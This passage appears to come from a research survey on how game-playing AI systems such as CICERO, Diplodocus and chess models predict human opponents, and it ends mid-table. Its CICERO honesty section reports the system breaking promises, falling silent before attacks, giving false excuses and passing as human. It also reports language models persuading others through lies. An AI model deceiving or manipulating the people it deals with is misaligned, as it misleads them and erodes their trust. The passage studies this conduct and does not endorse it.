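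Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too large to conclude that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The 4-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error of about 6. The results do support the claim that Diplodocus played at least at expert level among these participants.

The gap of 10 to 11 points in games among programs is far too large to be due to chance. However, five of the eight programs in that test used DiL-piKL, so they resembled the players that Diplodocus had learned to expect. BRBot also did better with people than with these programs. The test is good evidence that Diplodocus plays better with planners of this kind, but weaker evidence about how well it plays with people.

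The three experts who reviewed the games all named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest player and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about which version, and one rated Diplodocus-Low "very weak". All three criticised BRBot's cooperation. One described it as signalling "hyperactively" to every neighbour at once, which communicates nothing. Another said that it sometimes supported moves that would have made it lose supply centres.

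### Why it helps to treat people as planners

BRBot and Diplodocus both relied on a model of people, but BRBot's model made too many mistakes. Suppose an attack gains 0.5 if a neighbour leaves a supply centre undefended and loses 0.1 otherwise. If the model leaves the centre undefended 30% of the time, the attack earns 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.08 on average. If people do so only 5% of the time, it loses 0.07 on average. A program trained against such a model will learn many attacks that work on the model but fail against people.

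DiL-piKL corrects the model by taking into account that people want to win. Some of its simulated players defend the centre because leaving it open would hurt their chances, even if the clone would not defend it. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that people are less likely than a clone to make very bad moves, and that a program trained only against clones adapts too closely to the clones' quirks.

Errors of this kind also distort a program's evaluation of positions. In Diplomacy, a few units can sometimes form a "stalemate line", which no attacker can break as long as the defenders support each other correctly every turn. A clone eventually gives a wrong order, so a program that expects clone-like play will predict that the line is about to collapse, while one that expects competent defenders will value the position correctly.

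Experiments in Hanabi have given mixed results. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* reported two large experiments with people, in which a program that used piKL and learned from a large set of human games did better than a best response to a clone. Dizdarević and colleagues instead limited the methods they tested to 1,858 two-player games. Self-play with a penalty averaged 12.8 points out of 25, compared with 19.4 for a best response to a clone and 21.0 for off-belief learning, which uses no human games. In the three-player version, which had 1,221 games, the penalty method did better than the best response to a clone, by 14.0 to 11.9. The test partners in this study were programs that imitated people. An anchor made from too little data is evidently a poor guide to Hanabi's conventions.

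### How much human data an anchor needs

Other tasks need far less human data. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a simulated driver on the equivalent of about 63 years of self-play. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The reward included nothing for keeping a normal distance or giving way, so they added a penalty for departing from the behaviour of a model trained to imitate human drivers.

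| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions with recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% |

The driver trained with the penalty also kept a greater distance from other cars and gave way at junctions, while the one trained by self-play alone drove very fast. The other road users in this test followed recorded paths and didn't react to the program. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well the results would carry over to real roads. In the 200 hardest scenarios, the rate of at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

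Half an hour of driving data is probably enough because drivers share a few simple conventions and repeat them constantly, and because self-play can teach the rest. But the program can't learn much from so little data about any particular driver it will meet.

*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used piKL's formula to calculate target strategies for no-press Diplomacy and trained a language model to reproduce them one unit at a time. The resulting program beat CICERO in games without messages, with an estimated 1.5% as much training data.

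### No model of a named person

Before a game, Diplodocus had only general information about how people play. Its anchor is a population model trained on the pooled games of thousands of players. The model's inputs describe the board, earlier orders, the season and the scoring system, but not who is playing. The researchers also shuffled the labels of the seven players during training so that the model couldn't associate habits with a particular seat.

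Diplodocus also didn't infer each opponent's type, such as whether they tended to plan or act out of habit, from their moves. It used the same mixture of lambdas for everyone. Its predictions could still respond to an attack or an offer of support in the current game, because its inputs included earlier orders. But one of the experts noticed that when a player declined an alliance, Diplodocus-High often kept proposing it instead of looking for another partner.

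Bakhtin and colleagues point out that knowing other players' styles, and using that knowledge to decide whom to trust, is an important part of Diplomacy. Their tournament kept all players anonymous, so when Diplodocus came first without models of individual players, its opponents couldn't use what they knew about one another from earlier games. The Hanabi researchers suggested adapting the penalty to each player in repeated games as future work.

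## What did CICERO know about its opponents, and what won its games?

Diplodocus did well against people without exchanging messages with them. In full Diplomacy, players negotiate privately before each turn, so an opponent's messages are also evidence of what they will do. CICERO used its conversations to predict and influence each player's orders.

### How a message changes the plan

CICERO's language model had 2.7 billion parameters. It learned first from internet text and then from about 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games on webDiplomacy.net. It wrote the messages, while a separate planner chose the moves, using networks that had improved through self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the following steps for each turn:

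1. A network trained on human games predicts the orders of all seven players from the board, their recent orders and the messages CICERO has sent and received. These predictions form the anchor policy, so a new message can change them.
2. For each opponent, CICERO runs DiL-piKL, the planning method with several player types, between itself and that opponent alone. Each of the two chooses among up to 35 plausible sets of orders, and a faster network that ignores messages fills in the other five players.
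3. CICERO combines the six predictions. It samples 1,000 combinations of orders and gives more weight to those that fit together the way people's orders tend to.
4. It picks the orders that earn the most against these predictions, with a slight preference for orders that fit its conversations.
5. Before writing to a player, it pairs its own planned orders with orders it would like that player to choose. This pair is the "intent" of the message. The recipient's half must be something the recipient might plausibly do and people would plausibly discuss. Among the options that qualify, CICERO takes the one that is best for itself.
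6. The language model writes candidate messages that fit the intent, and several filters reject some of them.

CICERO repeats this process whenever it sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, it submits its latest orders.

CICERO predicts each opponent separately because their conversations are private. If CICERO, playing Italy, tells Austria that it will move to Venice, France can't react to a message it never saw. The third step accounts for the conversations CICERO can't see. For example, Germany may have promised to support France into either Ruhr or Munich. CICERO doesn't know which, but it can expect the French move and the German support to match.

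CICERO's filters remove three kinds of message. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and in the league games they rejected 53% of the candidates. Another filter rejects messages that would make CICERO's planned orders look less likely, since such messages probably contradict the plan. The last one estimates how each message would change the recipient's orders and CICERO's expected score. If the expected scores of the best and worst of eight candidates differ enough, it drops the worst three. For example, if CICERO plans to attack Italy, a message that reveals the attack would lead Italy to defend, so it scores badly and CICERO is unlikely to send it.

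### Predicting players who may be lying

The anchor policy is easy to fool by itself. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) gives an example in which the network predicted with 94% probability that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, though England had not agreed to this, and the network's prediction changed to Belgium with 85% probability. In human games, people usually send such thanks after a real agreement, and the network had learned that association without learning what causes it.

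CICERO's planning protects against this by taking into account what each player would gain, so it can discount a promise without judging whether it is a lie. Suppose an opponent promises to retreat, and the anchor policy therefore puts the chance of an attack at only 10%. CICERO assumes six equally common player types, with lambdas from 0.001 to 0.3. If attacking would raise the opponent's score by 5 percentage points, the types with low lambdas attack almost every time and the type with the highest attacks about 12% of the time. The average across types is about 60%, but it falls to about 30% if attacking would gain only half a point. These figures leave out an adjustment that raises the lambdas when the position is more uncertain.

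In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, CICERO plays France and is fighting England, though both would benefit from stopping. CICERO proposes that England concentrate on Russia while France concentrates on Italy. The researchers worked out what it would do after three different replies:

| England's reply | CICERO's prediction | CICERO's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if France's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic | England withdraws to the North Sea, 85% likely | Withdraw the fleet as agreed and start moving armies away from the coast |
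| Refuses, because France has been fighting all game and might betray the agreement | England attacks, about 90% likely | Attack Edinburgh with the fleet and keep the armies on the coast |
| Agrees, but only if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland | Leaving both would make France too vulnerable | Withdraw the fleet but keep the armies on the coast |

The first two replies change CICERO's plan by changing what it expects England to do. The third is as friendly as the first, but CICERO accepts only the part of the deal that doesn't expose it to attack.

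### What it did not know about a player

CICERO used a population model, which predicted what people tend to do given the board, the previous orders and the messages in the current conversation. Its networks also received a rating from 1 to 5, which in training represented the player's strength. When CICERO wrote messages, the researchers always set the rating to 5 to make it imitate the top fifth of players, so the rating gave it no information about the opponent.

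Like Diplodocus, CICERO used the same mixture of player types for every opponent and kept no lasting profile of anyone. Players in the league couldn't see each other's usernames during a game, so the human players had no profiles to consult either.

CICERO also did not model how its messages would affect its relationships with other players. It considered only how a message related to what players would do in the current turn. A human player might accept a small loss now to earn trust that helps five turns later, but CICERO's planner could not represent that exchange. Its value estimates came from training games without messages, although those games did reflect how people tend to coordinate their orders.

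### Forty games in an online league

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, CICERO played 40 games against 82 people in a league on webDiplomacy.net. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and CICERO sent 5,277 messages in total. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents.

The second figure follows from the first, because the players in each game share a fixed total. The equal share of 14.3% is a more informative comparison, and CICERO's average was 1.8 times that. Nine people had a higher average, but six of them had played only one game. Among the 46 participants who played more than one, CICERO came fourth, and the best averaged 35% over 11 games. CICERO also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, held within the league.

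The website told its users that it took part in AI research and that some game modes included AI players, but the researchers did not tell CICERO's opponents that they were facing a program in these games. According to the supplement, the researchers wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as a person, and they thought disclosure would make the evaluation unfair because people behave differently towards programs. In an earlier experiment without messages, several players said they had tried to identify the program in order to attack it. When the research ended, the researchers told every participant about CICERO, asked for consent to publish their conversations and offered them direct contact.

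No player sent a message during the games suggesting they had noticed that CICERO was an AI. One player said in a post-game chat that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped hide CICERO's mistakes, some of which people also make. In a test game, for example, it asked Italy to move to Venice and later said it disliked that move.

In discussing manipulation, the supplement also notes that someone could use similar methods to teach a person a skill or to defraud them. It mentions laws that require bots to identify themselves in commercial or political settings as one safeguard. Players in the league were not told about the bot until the games were over, so the results describe how people treat a player they assume to be human.

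### Was CICERO honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe CICERO as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The claim rests mainly on CICERO's design, which gives the language model the orders that CICERO actually plans to play. To teach the model to link orders and words, the researchers had to label millions of human messages with the plans behind them. People sometimes lie, so the researchers trained the labelling network without the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive. They estimated deception by how likely the other player was to complain of a lie on the next turn.

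CICERO's messages usually matched its plans, but not always. In five games played by an early version, annotators found that 20 of 1,013 messages contradicted its plan. The filter for such contradictions caught 65% of them but also rejected 24% of the other messages.

Critics focus on promises that CICERO did not keep. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies forms of deception by language models, cites Park and colleagues (2024) for the charge that CICERO promised to support allies while planning to attack them, and calls these betrayals premeditated. Whether that is right depends on what CICERO planned when it made each promise. The final orders alone can't show this, because CICERO could make a promise that matched its plan and then change the plan. If a promise contradicted the plan when CICERO made it, the design had failed, as it sometimes did in the early games.

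Nothing in CICERO's design made it keep its word for its own sake. When it chose its orders, the weight on staying consistent with its conversations (lambda) was only 0.003. If the conversation makes people 90% likely to keep an agreement and 10% likely to break it, the penalty for breaking it is 0.003 × log(9), or about 0.7 percentage points of expected score, so CICERO breaks the agreement for any larger gain. It also had a reason not to warn its partner of an attack, since a warning would lower the attack's expected value.

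Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop CICERO, is quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) as saying that CICERO stopped writing to a player once it had decided to act against them. The language model proposed honest messages about the plan, and the filter rejected all of them as strategically bad. The filter described in the supplement drops only three of every eight candidates, so other filters, or the network that determined whether to write at all, may also have contributed.

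On the next turn, according to Zijlstra, CICERO would "quite often" apologise and claim that it hadn't seen the other player's message in time. He thinks it learned this from human players, who often give the same excuse after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well unless CICERO repeated it with the same player. People often accepted the move as a mistake and continued to cooperate, which left CICERO in a better position.

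The safeguards would not necessarily have stopped a false excuse like this. An intent covers the current turn and planned future moves, so a false statement about why CICERO acted as it did last turn doesn't contradict it. The language model could produce the excuse by reproducing what people write in that situation, without understanding that it was untrue, and the excuse still misled CICERO's partner.

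*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) accepts that the researchers designed CICERO to be honest but still classifies it as deceptive, because it defines deception by what a system causes its targets to believe. The choice of definition explains much of the disagreement over CICERO's honesty. Bakhtin and colleagues are mostly right that when CICERO made statements about its moves, they matched its plans at the time. But its partners cared whether they could rely on those statements until the end of the turn, and CICERO could change its plans without telling them.

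*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best measurements of how often CICERO broke commitments and persuaded its opponents. The researchers ran 24 games in which two to four people played and copies of CICERO filled the remaining seats. The players knew in advance that a program was taking part. They entered their planned orders before each negotiation, and marked their own lies and the messages they believed to be lies. The researchers used a program to extract promised moves from the messages, and counted a commitment as broken if the sender's final orders did not include the promised move. They counted a persuasion attempt as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that was not in their original plan.

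| Sender and recipient | Messages | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a person | 6,960 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| CICERO to another copy | 13,319 | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to another person | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

People broke commitments to other people about twice as often as CICERO did. This comparison relies on a rough automatic measure, and only 51% of the commitments it flagged as broken really were. The measure also misses silence, false excuses and insincere general promises of alliance, and it doesn't distinguish a planned lie from a change of mind. CICERO could therefore score well on it while behaving as Zijlstra described.

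Players trusted CICERO less than they trusted each other, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. They were poor judges, recognising only five of the lies that people told one another. They also lied to CICERO at more than twice the rate they lied to other people. They marked 273 of their own messages to CICERO as lies and 45 of those to people, though they sent CICERO more messages overall. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people thought CICERO would not hold a grudge.

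### Tactics or talk?

Wongkamjan and colleagues argue that CICERO won through tactics and was a weaker communicator than people. In their games, copies of CICERO held 99 of the 168 seats and won 20 of the 24 games. If all players had been equally strong, CICERO would have won about 14, so its advantage was clear but smaller than the 20 wins suggest. Several copies also played in each game and may have found it easy to cooperate with each other, whereas in the 2022 league CICERO had to find its allies among people.

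The persuasion results in the table support their argument. When people tried to change another person's orders, they succeeded 21.1% of the time, about twice as often as CICERO did. But the players were trying to spot the program and became good at it, so some may have rejected its proposals because they had recognized it. CICERO also sent about 205 messages per seat, compared with 107 for people, which partly made up for its lower success rate.

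They also ran 180 games among seven copies of CICERO, only three of which could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent normal messages, messages limited to discussing moves, or random messages from old human games. The better of the first two options gained about 0.2 supply centres over random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. In these games, what CICERO wrote mattered little to its other copies, which rely heavily on their own estimates of what each player would gain, though people may respond more to messages.

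The CICERO team tested the system with parts removed. The table gives the average score of one player in simulated games against six copies of another program. The imitation program copies people's moves and messages.

| Single player | Score against six imitation programs | Score against six CICEROs |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| CICERO sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
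| CICERO without messages, ignoring those it received | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| CICERO with value estimates learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Imitation program | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Against other CICEROs, a player that neither wrote nor read messages lost about a quarter of its share. Replacing the value estimates learned through self-play with ones from human games reduced the share more, and replacing CICERO entirely with an imitation program reduced it by over two thirds. Good planning therefore mattered more than communication, though communication still helped. This is compatible with the results of Wongkamjan and colleagues, who compared useful messages with random ones, whereas the CICERO team measured how much a player lost by being the only one cut off from the conversation.

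*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* cautions against concluding from the column for imitation programs that talking is enormously valuable. In human games, players exchange more friendly messages with their allies, so the imitation programs learned to treat players who sent them many messages as allies, almost regardless of the messages' content. CICERO scored slightly higher when the researchers turned off its filters for nonsense, because it then sent more messages.

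In the league games against people, CICERO's final orders included an average of 2.6 support moves per game that matched what the other player actually did. The orders it would have played at the start of each turn, before any negotiation, would have included 2.1. Diplodocus, which can't read messages, would have managed 1.6, while people managed 3.5. Conversation improved CICERO's coordination by about a quarter but left it well behind people. CICERO still beat most of them, which suggests that its advantage came from choosing better moves. Neither team had people play full Diplomacy against a version of CICERO that couldn't talk, which would have been the most direct test.

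Good moves alone can also influence people. Dharna and colleagues report a game without messages in which Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus entered one of his home centres, which players normally treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units for no tactical purpose, which he took as an offer of alliance. When he left himself slightly exposed, it attacked and crippled him.

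Zijlstra also noticed that when Diplodocus played Germany, it often built fleets early and left its border with France weak. Most players in France's position could have attacked but didn't, because they thought a Germany with a navy was no threat to them. The strategy depended on how people generally see such a position, and it didn't require conversation or knowledge of the particular person playing France.

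### Language-model players since CICERO

General-purpose language models can now play full Diplomacy without special training. The 2025 and 2026 studies described here tested them against other programs or on recorded games, and none had a model negotiate with people in a live game.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had language models play France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models did better on average. OpenAI's o3 outscored Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 by 3.1 points when nobody could send messages (p = 0.021), but by only 0.65 points when everyone could (p = 0.79). The researchers suspect that o3's good relations with other players led it to hold back from taking their territory. Like CICERO's tests, these results suggest that skill at planning and skill at negotiating are separate advantages, and that negotiation can reduce a better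 planner's advantage.

*SPIN-Bench* (2025) also found that negotiation could have counterintuitive effects on strong planners such as OpenAI's o1. The models' messages almost always matched their stated objectives, but most models were less flexible than skilled human negotiators.

Duffy and colleagues also tested persuasion. Turkey began as the enemy of all six other players, each a copy of another small model, Mistral-Small, and had one round of negotiation to improve relations. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoning or appeals to empathy and fairness. This may be a weakness of that model, and an improved attitude in one round does not amount to a useful alliance. But Zijlstra also saw behaviour that included apologies work on people.

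*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label messages in about 4,000 human games for eight tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and reassuring. Players who used any of these more often in a year tended to gain more supply centres. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation with gains (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20).

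These correlations are weak, since a correlation of 0.24 corresponds to about 6% of the variation in gains. They also don't show that the messages caused the gains, because people who wrote more used more of every tactic, and a player with a willing ally has more to write about. But eventual winners negotiated more than losers who controlled the same number of centres, so a stronger position alone doesn't explain the pattern.

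Li and colleagues then had three open models reply to messages from the human games. The models used the tactics in different proportions from people and were especially poor at reassurance and at sharing personal thoughts. Training them on 18,420 messages from players who went on to gain centres brought their style closer to that of people, but Li and colleagues did not test whether this would help the models win. The largest model had 24 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

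Most other recent progress, like that of Xu and colleagues, has been in choosing moves. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 spread its units over three fronts and stayed at five centres for 13 phases, while the paper's own program reached six by having the same two fleets support each other turn after turn.

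## Does a model of the particular opponent beat a model of people in general?

CICERO and Diplodocus both beat most of their human opponents without keeping a profile of any of them, though profiles might have helped. An individual model is worth building only if it predicts a person better than a population model does, and if the better predictions change the program's choices so that it wins more. Researchers have measured prediction far more often than winning. Their best data come from chess, where millions of people leave a record of every move they make.

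### How well population models predict chess moves

The usual measure of accuracy is the share of positions in which the model's first guess is the move the player chose. No model can reach 100%, because the same player may choose different moves in the same position.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the Maia networks, one for each band of ratings, which serves as a crude player type. Jacob and colleagues measured their accuracy in predicting players' moves at 51.1% for players rated around 1100, 52.4% around 1500 and 53.2% around 1900.

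Later population models do considerably better. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from fast online games.

| Model | Sees earlier moves of the game | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | no | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | no | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | yes | 53.7% |
| Allie, with search | yes | 55.9% |
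| Maia-3 | yes | 57.1% |

Maia-3 takes as input both players' ratings, the current position and the seven positions before it. Monroe and colleagues found that this short history raised accuracy substantially, and that a longer one did not improve it significantly. They suggest that earlier moves reveal a player's plans and weaknesses. A population model can therefore learn something about its opponent during a game, much as CICERO did from messages, without any record of their earlier games.

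### Fitting a model to one player

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) built a model of each of 400 players by further training a Maia network on that player's games. They compared each model with the "nearest Maia", the network trained on players of about the same rating. The test left out each side's first five moves, which players often know by heart.

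| Games the person had played | Nearest Maia | Individual model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

When trained on 1,000 games, the individual model was worse than the population model. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect that it had learned chance patterns in those games instead of the player's lasting habits. Few people have played enough games to avoid this problem. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours to play, and that fewer than 1% of players on the website Lichess have played that many.

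Tang and colleagues reduced the number of games needed to about 20 by using data from other players. They trained one network on many well-documented players of different strengths, each represented by a list of numbers that adjusts the network's predictions. A second network identifies which of these players a new player resembles and blends their lists into a starting point. Training on the new player's own games then adjusts the blend.

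This raised accuracy from 51.5% to 53.2% with 20 games, and to only 53.7% with 500. Adjusting Maia-2 directly on the same 20 games, without the training on other players, reached 51.9%. Most of the gain from 20 games therefore depended on what the network had already learned about how players differ.

Both gains look modest compared with the improvement in population models. Maia-3 beat the original Maia by 5.5 points on the same positions, slightly more than McIlroy-Young and colleagues gained from 40,000 games by one person.

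The gain in accuracy also shrinks among the strongest players. In preliminary attempts, McIlroy-Young and colleagues could not reproduce their improvement for grandmasters. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, 2026) fitted Maia-2 to 16 famous players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 45.5%. The largest improvement was 1.4 percentage points, for Alexander Alekhine, and the fitted model was slightly less accurate for three of the 16.

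Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, measured how much knowing a player's identity improves Maia-3's predictions. Carlson scored predictions by the probability the model gave to the move actually played, which is more sensitive than counting correct first guesses. Knowing the player reduced prediction error by 0.41% among players rated above 2500 and by 1.10% among club players. Among club players, the gain was largest (1.39%) for the weakest, who choose among a wider range of moves. The gain reached 1.46% for players rated 2900 to 3000, but Carlson notes that part of this reflects differences in skill, which Maia-3 captures poorly at that level.

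A different kind of information, a chess engine's evaluation of each plausible move, helped far more with the best players. When Carlson gave the model these evaluations, its error fell by 21.9% among players rated above 3000. Elite players calculate, so a model predicts them much better when it can check which natural-looking moves fail. In Go, the same addition helped with professionals and made almost no difference with amateurs. Similarly, Diplodocus did better by treating people as planners than by only copying them.

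Carlson's method describes each player with 32 numbers and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, whereas McIlroy-Young and colleagues retrained the whole network on thousands of games. Fully retraining a model like Maia-3 might capture more of a player's individuality than 32 numbers can.

### Easy to recognise, hard to predict

The same individual models can identify people from their games. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested all 400 on 100 games by an unnamed player, and the model that made the most correct predictions belonged to that player 98% of the time. Tang and colleagues identified the right player among 1,100 candidates 89% of the time from about 20 games.

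A small advantage per move is enough to recognise a player because it adds up over many moves. Suppose the right person's model predicts 55% of moves and everyone else's predicts 50%. Over 100 games, or about 4,000 moves, the right model should predict 2,200 moves and each of the others 2,000. If moves are independent, chance typically shifts each count by only about 32, so the right model stands out clearly. In a single game of 40 moves, the expected counts are 22 and 20, and chance typically shifts each by about 3. Success at recognising a player is therefore poor evidence that a model can predict their next move.

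Knowledge of a particular person is most useful in situations that person has faced many times before. Much of what identifies players is the moves they repeat. Given ten games, McIlroy-Young and colleagues identified 86% of players from all their moves, but only 11% when they left out the first 15 moves by each side. The individual models also had their greatest advantage in openings, where they scored 0.92 on the paper's measure of prediction error, against 2.40 for Maia. In the rest of the game, the figures were 1.95 and 2.15.

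McIlroy-Young and colleagues identified 98.9% of players from their serious errors alone, slightly more than from all their moves. Good players often agree on the best move, but there are many ways to go wrong, and each person seems to favour certain ones. The individual models predicted serious errors better than Maia did, but were still more accurate on good moves than on bad ones.

This matters because an opponent profits from errors, and population models predict them badly. *Otter* (2026) presents a model that also uses the clock and earlier moves, and reports that the model systematically underpredicts blunders. Like Maia, it learns the most common move and so misses unusual mistakes. *Otter* describes this as a limitation of all earlier models of human chess. BRBot's model of Diplomacy players had the opposite fault of predicting errors that people seldom made.

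### From better predictions to better results

None of these chess studies had a program play against the person it had modelled. McIlroy-Young and colleagues doubt that their models would help somebody cheat during a game, because knowing the best move is more useful than knowing what the opponent will do next. But they warn that a player could practise against a model of a specific opponent and so become more likely to beat that person.

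A better prediction helps only if it changes a decision. In the earlier Diplomacy example, an attack gains 0.5 if a neighbour leaves a supply centre undefended and loses 0.1 otherwise, so it breaks even if the neighbour leaves the centre undefended one time in six. If people do so 30% of the time on average, attacking everybody gains an average of 0.08 per attack.

If every player leaves the centre open between 25% and 35% of the time, a perfect individual model adds nothing, because attacking is right against all of them. If half of the players leave it open 50% of the time and the other half 10%, the program should attack only the first group. It then earns 0.2 against half of its opponents and nothing against the rest, an average of 0.10, so perfect knowledge of the individual raises its earnings by a quarter. The chess results, with gains of a few points in accuracy at most, look more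 like the first case for the average move. Openings and habitual errors, where players differ more, may look like the second.

The Rock-Paper-Scissors program that Arai and colleagues tested did win by adapting to each person, but only by a small margin.

### Predicting people outside games

Most people leave far less data than chess players do. Some researchers have tried to make up for this by training a single model on many people and many kinds of decision. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a model called Centaur by training Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments.

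For people outside its training data, Centaur predicted each choice from the choices the same person had already made in the experiment. It did better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. Judging by its scores, it gave the option a person chose a geometric mean probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Like Maia-3, Centaur is a population model that adjusts to a person as a session goes on.

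Planning several steps ahead against somebody is harder than predicting their next choice from their real history, because the program has to simulate responses to events that haven't happened yet and base later predictions on its own earlier guesses. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur this way in three tasks. In one, a repeated choice between two slot machines, Centaur earned about as much as people did. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) argues that Centaur does not reliably generate human behaviour in this way. The paper also reports a card-sorting task outside Centaur's training data, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. Centaur kept to the old rule more often than people did, and a specialised model beat it.

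*Cross-Centaur* (2026) used a person's behaviour in one task to predict their choices in another. In a task with two slot machines, the correlation between people's predicted and actual losses from poor choices was 0.84, which suggests that some individual tendencies carry over between tasks. Individual choices may still be hard to predict, because these losses are totals over many choices, in which random variation tends to cancel out. People also differed from one another more than the model predicted.

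Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, studied what two hours of conversation reveal about someone. An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 American adults about their lives and views. The participants also answered surveys and played five economic games for real money, including one in which they decided how much to share with a stranger. In the latest version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then used information about each person to predict their answers and choices.

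| Prediction based on | Survey questions answered correctly | Correlation with personality scores | Average error in economic games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

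In the last column, 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the largest possible error. For the survey questions, always guessing the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, so the demographic facts added almost nothing. The interviews and surveys closed most of the remaining gap between the predictions and people's own consistency.

These results are much more favourable to individual models than those of Peng and colleagues, whose digital twins were no more accurate than predictions from demographic facts. Different tests probably explain some of the gap. Peng and colleagues used new studies on topics from luxury goods to hiring algorithms, whereas Park and colleagues asked about politics, religion, family and other subjects that come up in a life story. Park and colleagues estimated that participants' interviews contained direct answers to about one survey question in ten,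 and that the answers to about four in ten could be inferred. The studies also used different language models.

The economic games are the part of the study closest to strategic play, and the personal information did not improve predictions there. Claude's predictions were about as accurate as guessing the average choice for everyone, which gave an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues also trained an open language model on other participants' choices in the same games. Its error was 0.24, but largely because it predicted nearly the same choice for every person, so it was in effect a population model.

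People's choices in these games had a correlation of 0.90 with their choices two weeks later, so there was plenty of stable individual behaviour to predict. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture what people say they value without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

The predictions also overstated how rational people were, in the sense of choosing what earned them the most money. Peng and colleagues had found the same distortion in their twins. Adding the interviews and surveys roughly halved seven other distortions that Park and colleagues measured but did not reduce this one. A program that relied on such a model would expect people to be too selfish and might refuse to cooperate with people who were willing. It would also tend to miss the kinds of error it could exploit, much as chess models miss blunders.

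### Patrols against human attackers

Security planners would like to exploit their opponents' errors but often don't know who those opponents are. In a security game, a defender has too few guards to protect every target, so the defender randomizes the guards' schedule. An attacker learns how often each target is guarded and then chooses one to attack. Airport police and wildlife rangers face this kind of problem.

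The standard solution assumes that the attacker always picks the best target, which people don't reliably do. One alternative is quantal response, in which worse errors are rarer and a rationality parameter sets how often the attacker errs. The computer scientist Milind Tambe and others developed another model, SUQR, in which the attacker weighs visible features of a target, such as its value and how often guards are there. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) gives the probability of choosing target i as proportional to e^(w·v), where v lists the target's features and w lists the weight that people put on each.

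Suppose one guard must divide each day between target A, worth 10, and target B, worth 4. If an attacker hits an unguarded target, the attacker gains its value and the defender loses the same amount. An attack on a guarded target has no effect. At equilibrium, the guard spends 5/7 of the time at A, so the attacker gains 2.86 on average from attacking either target. The table gives the defender's average loss against three kinds of attacker.

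| Time at A | Always picks the best target | Errs at random (quantal response) | Goes for A 80% of the time, drawn by its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% (equilibrium) | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
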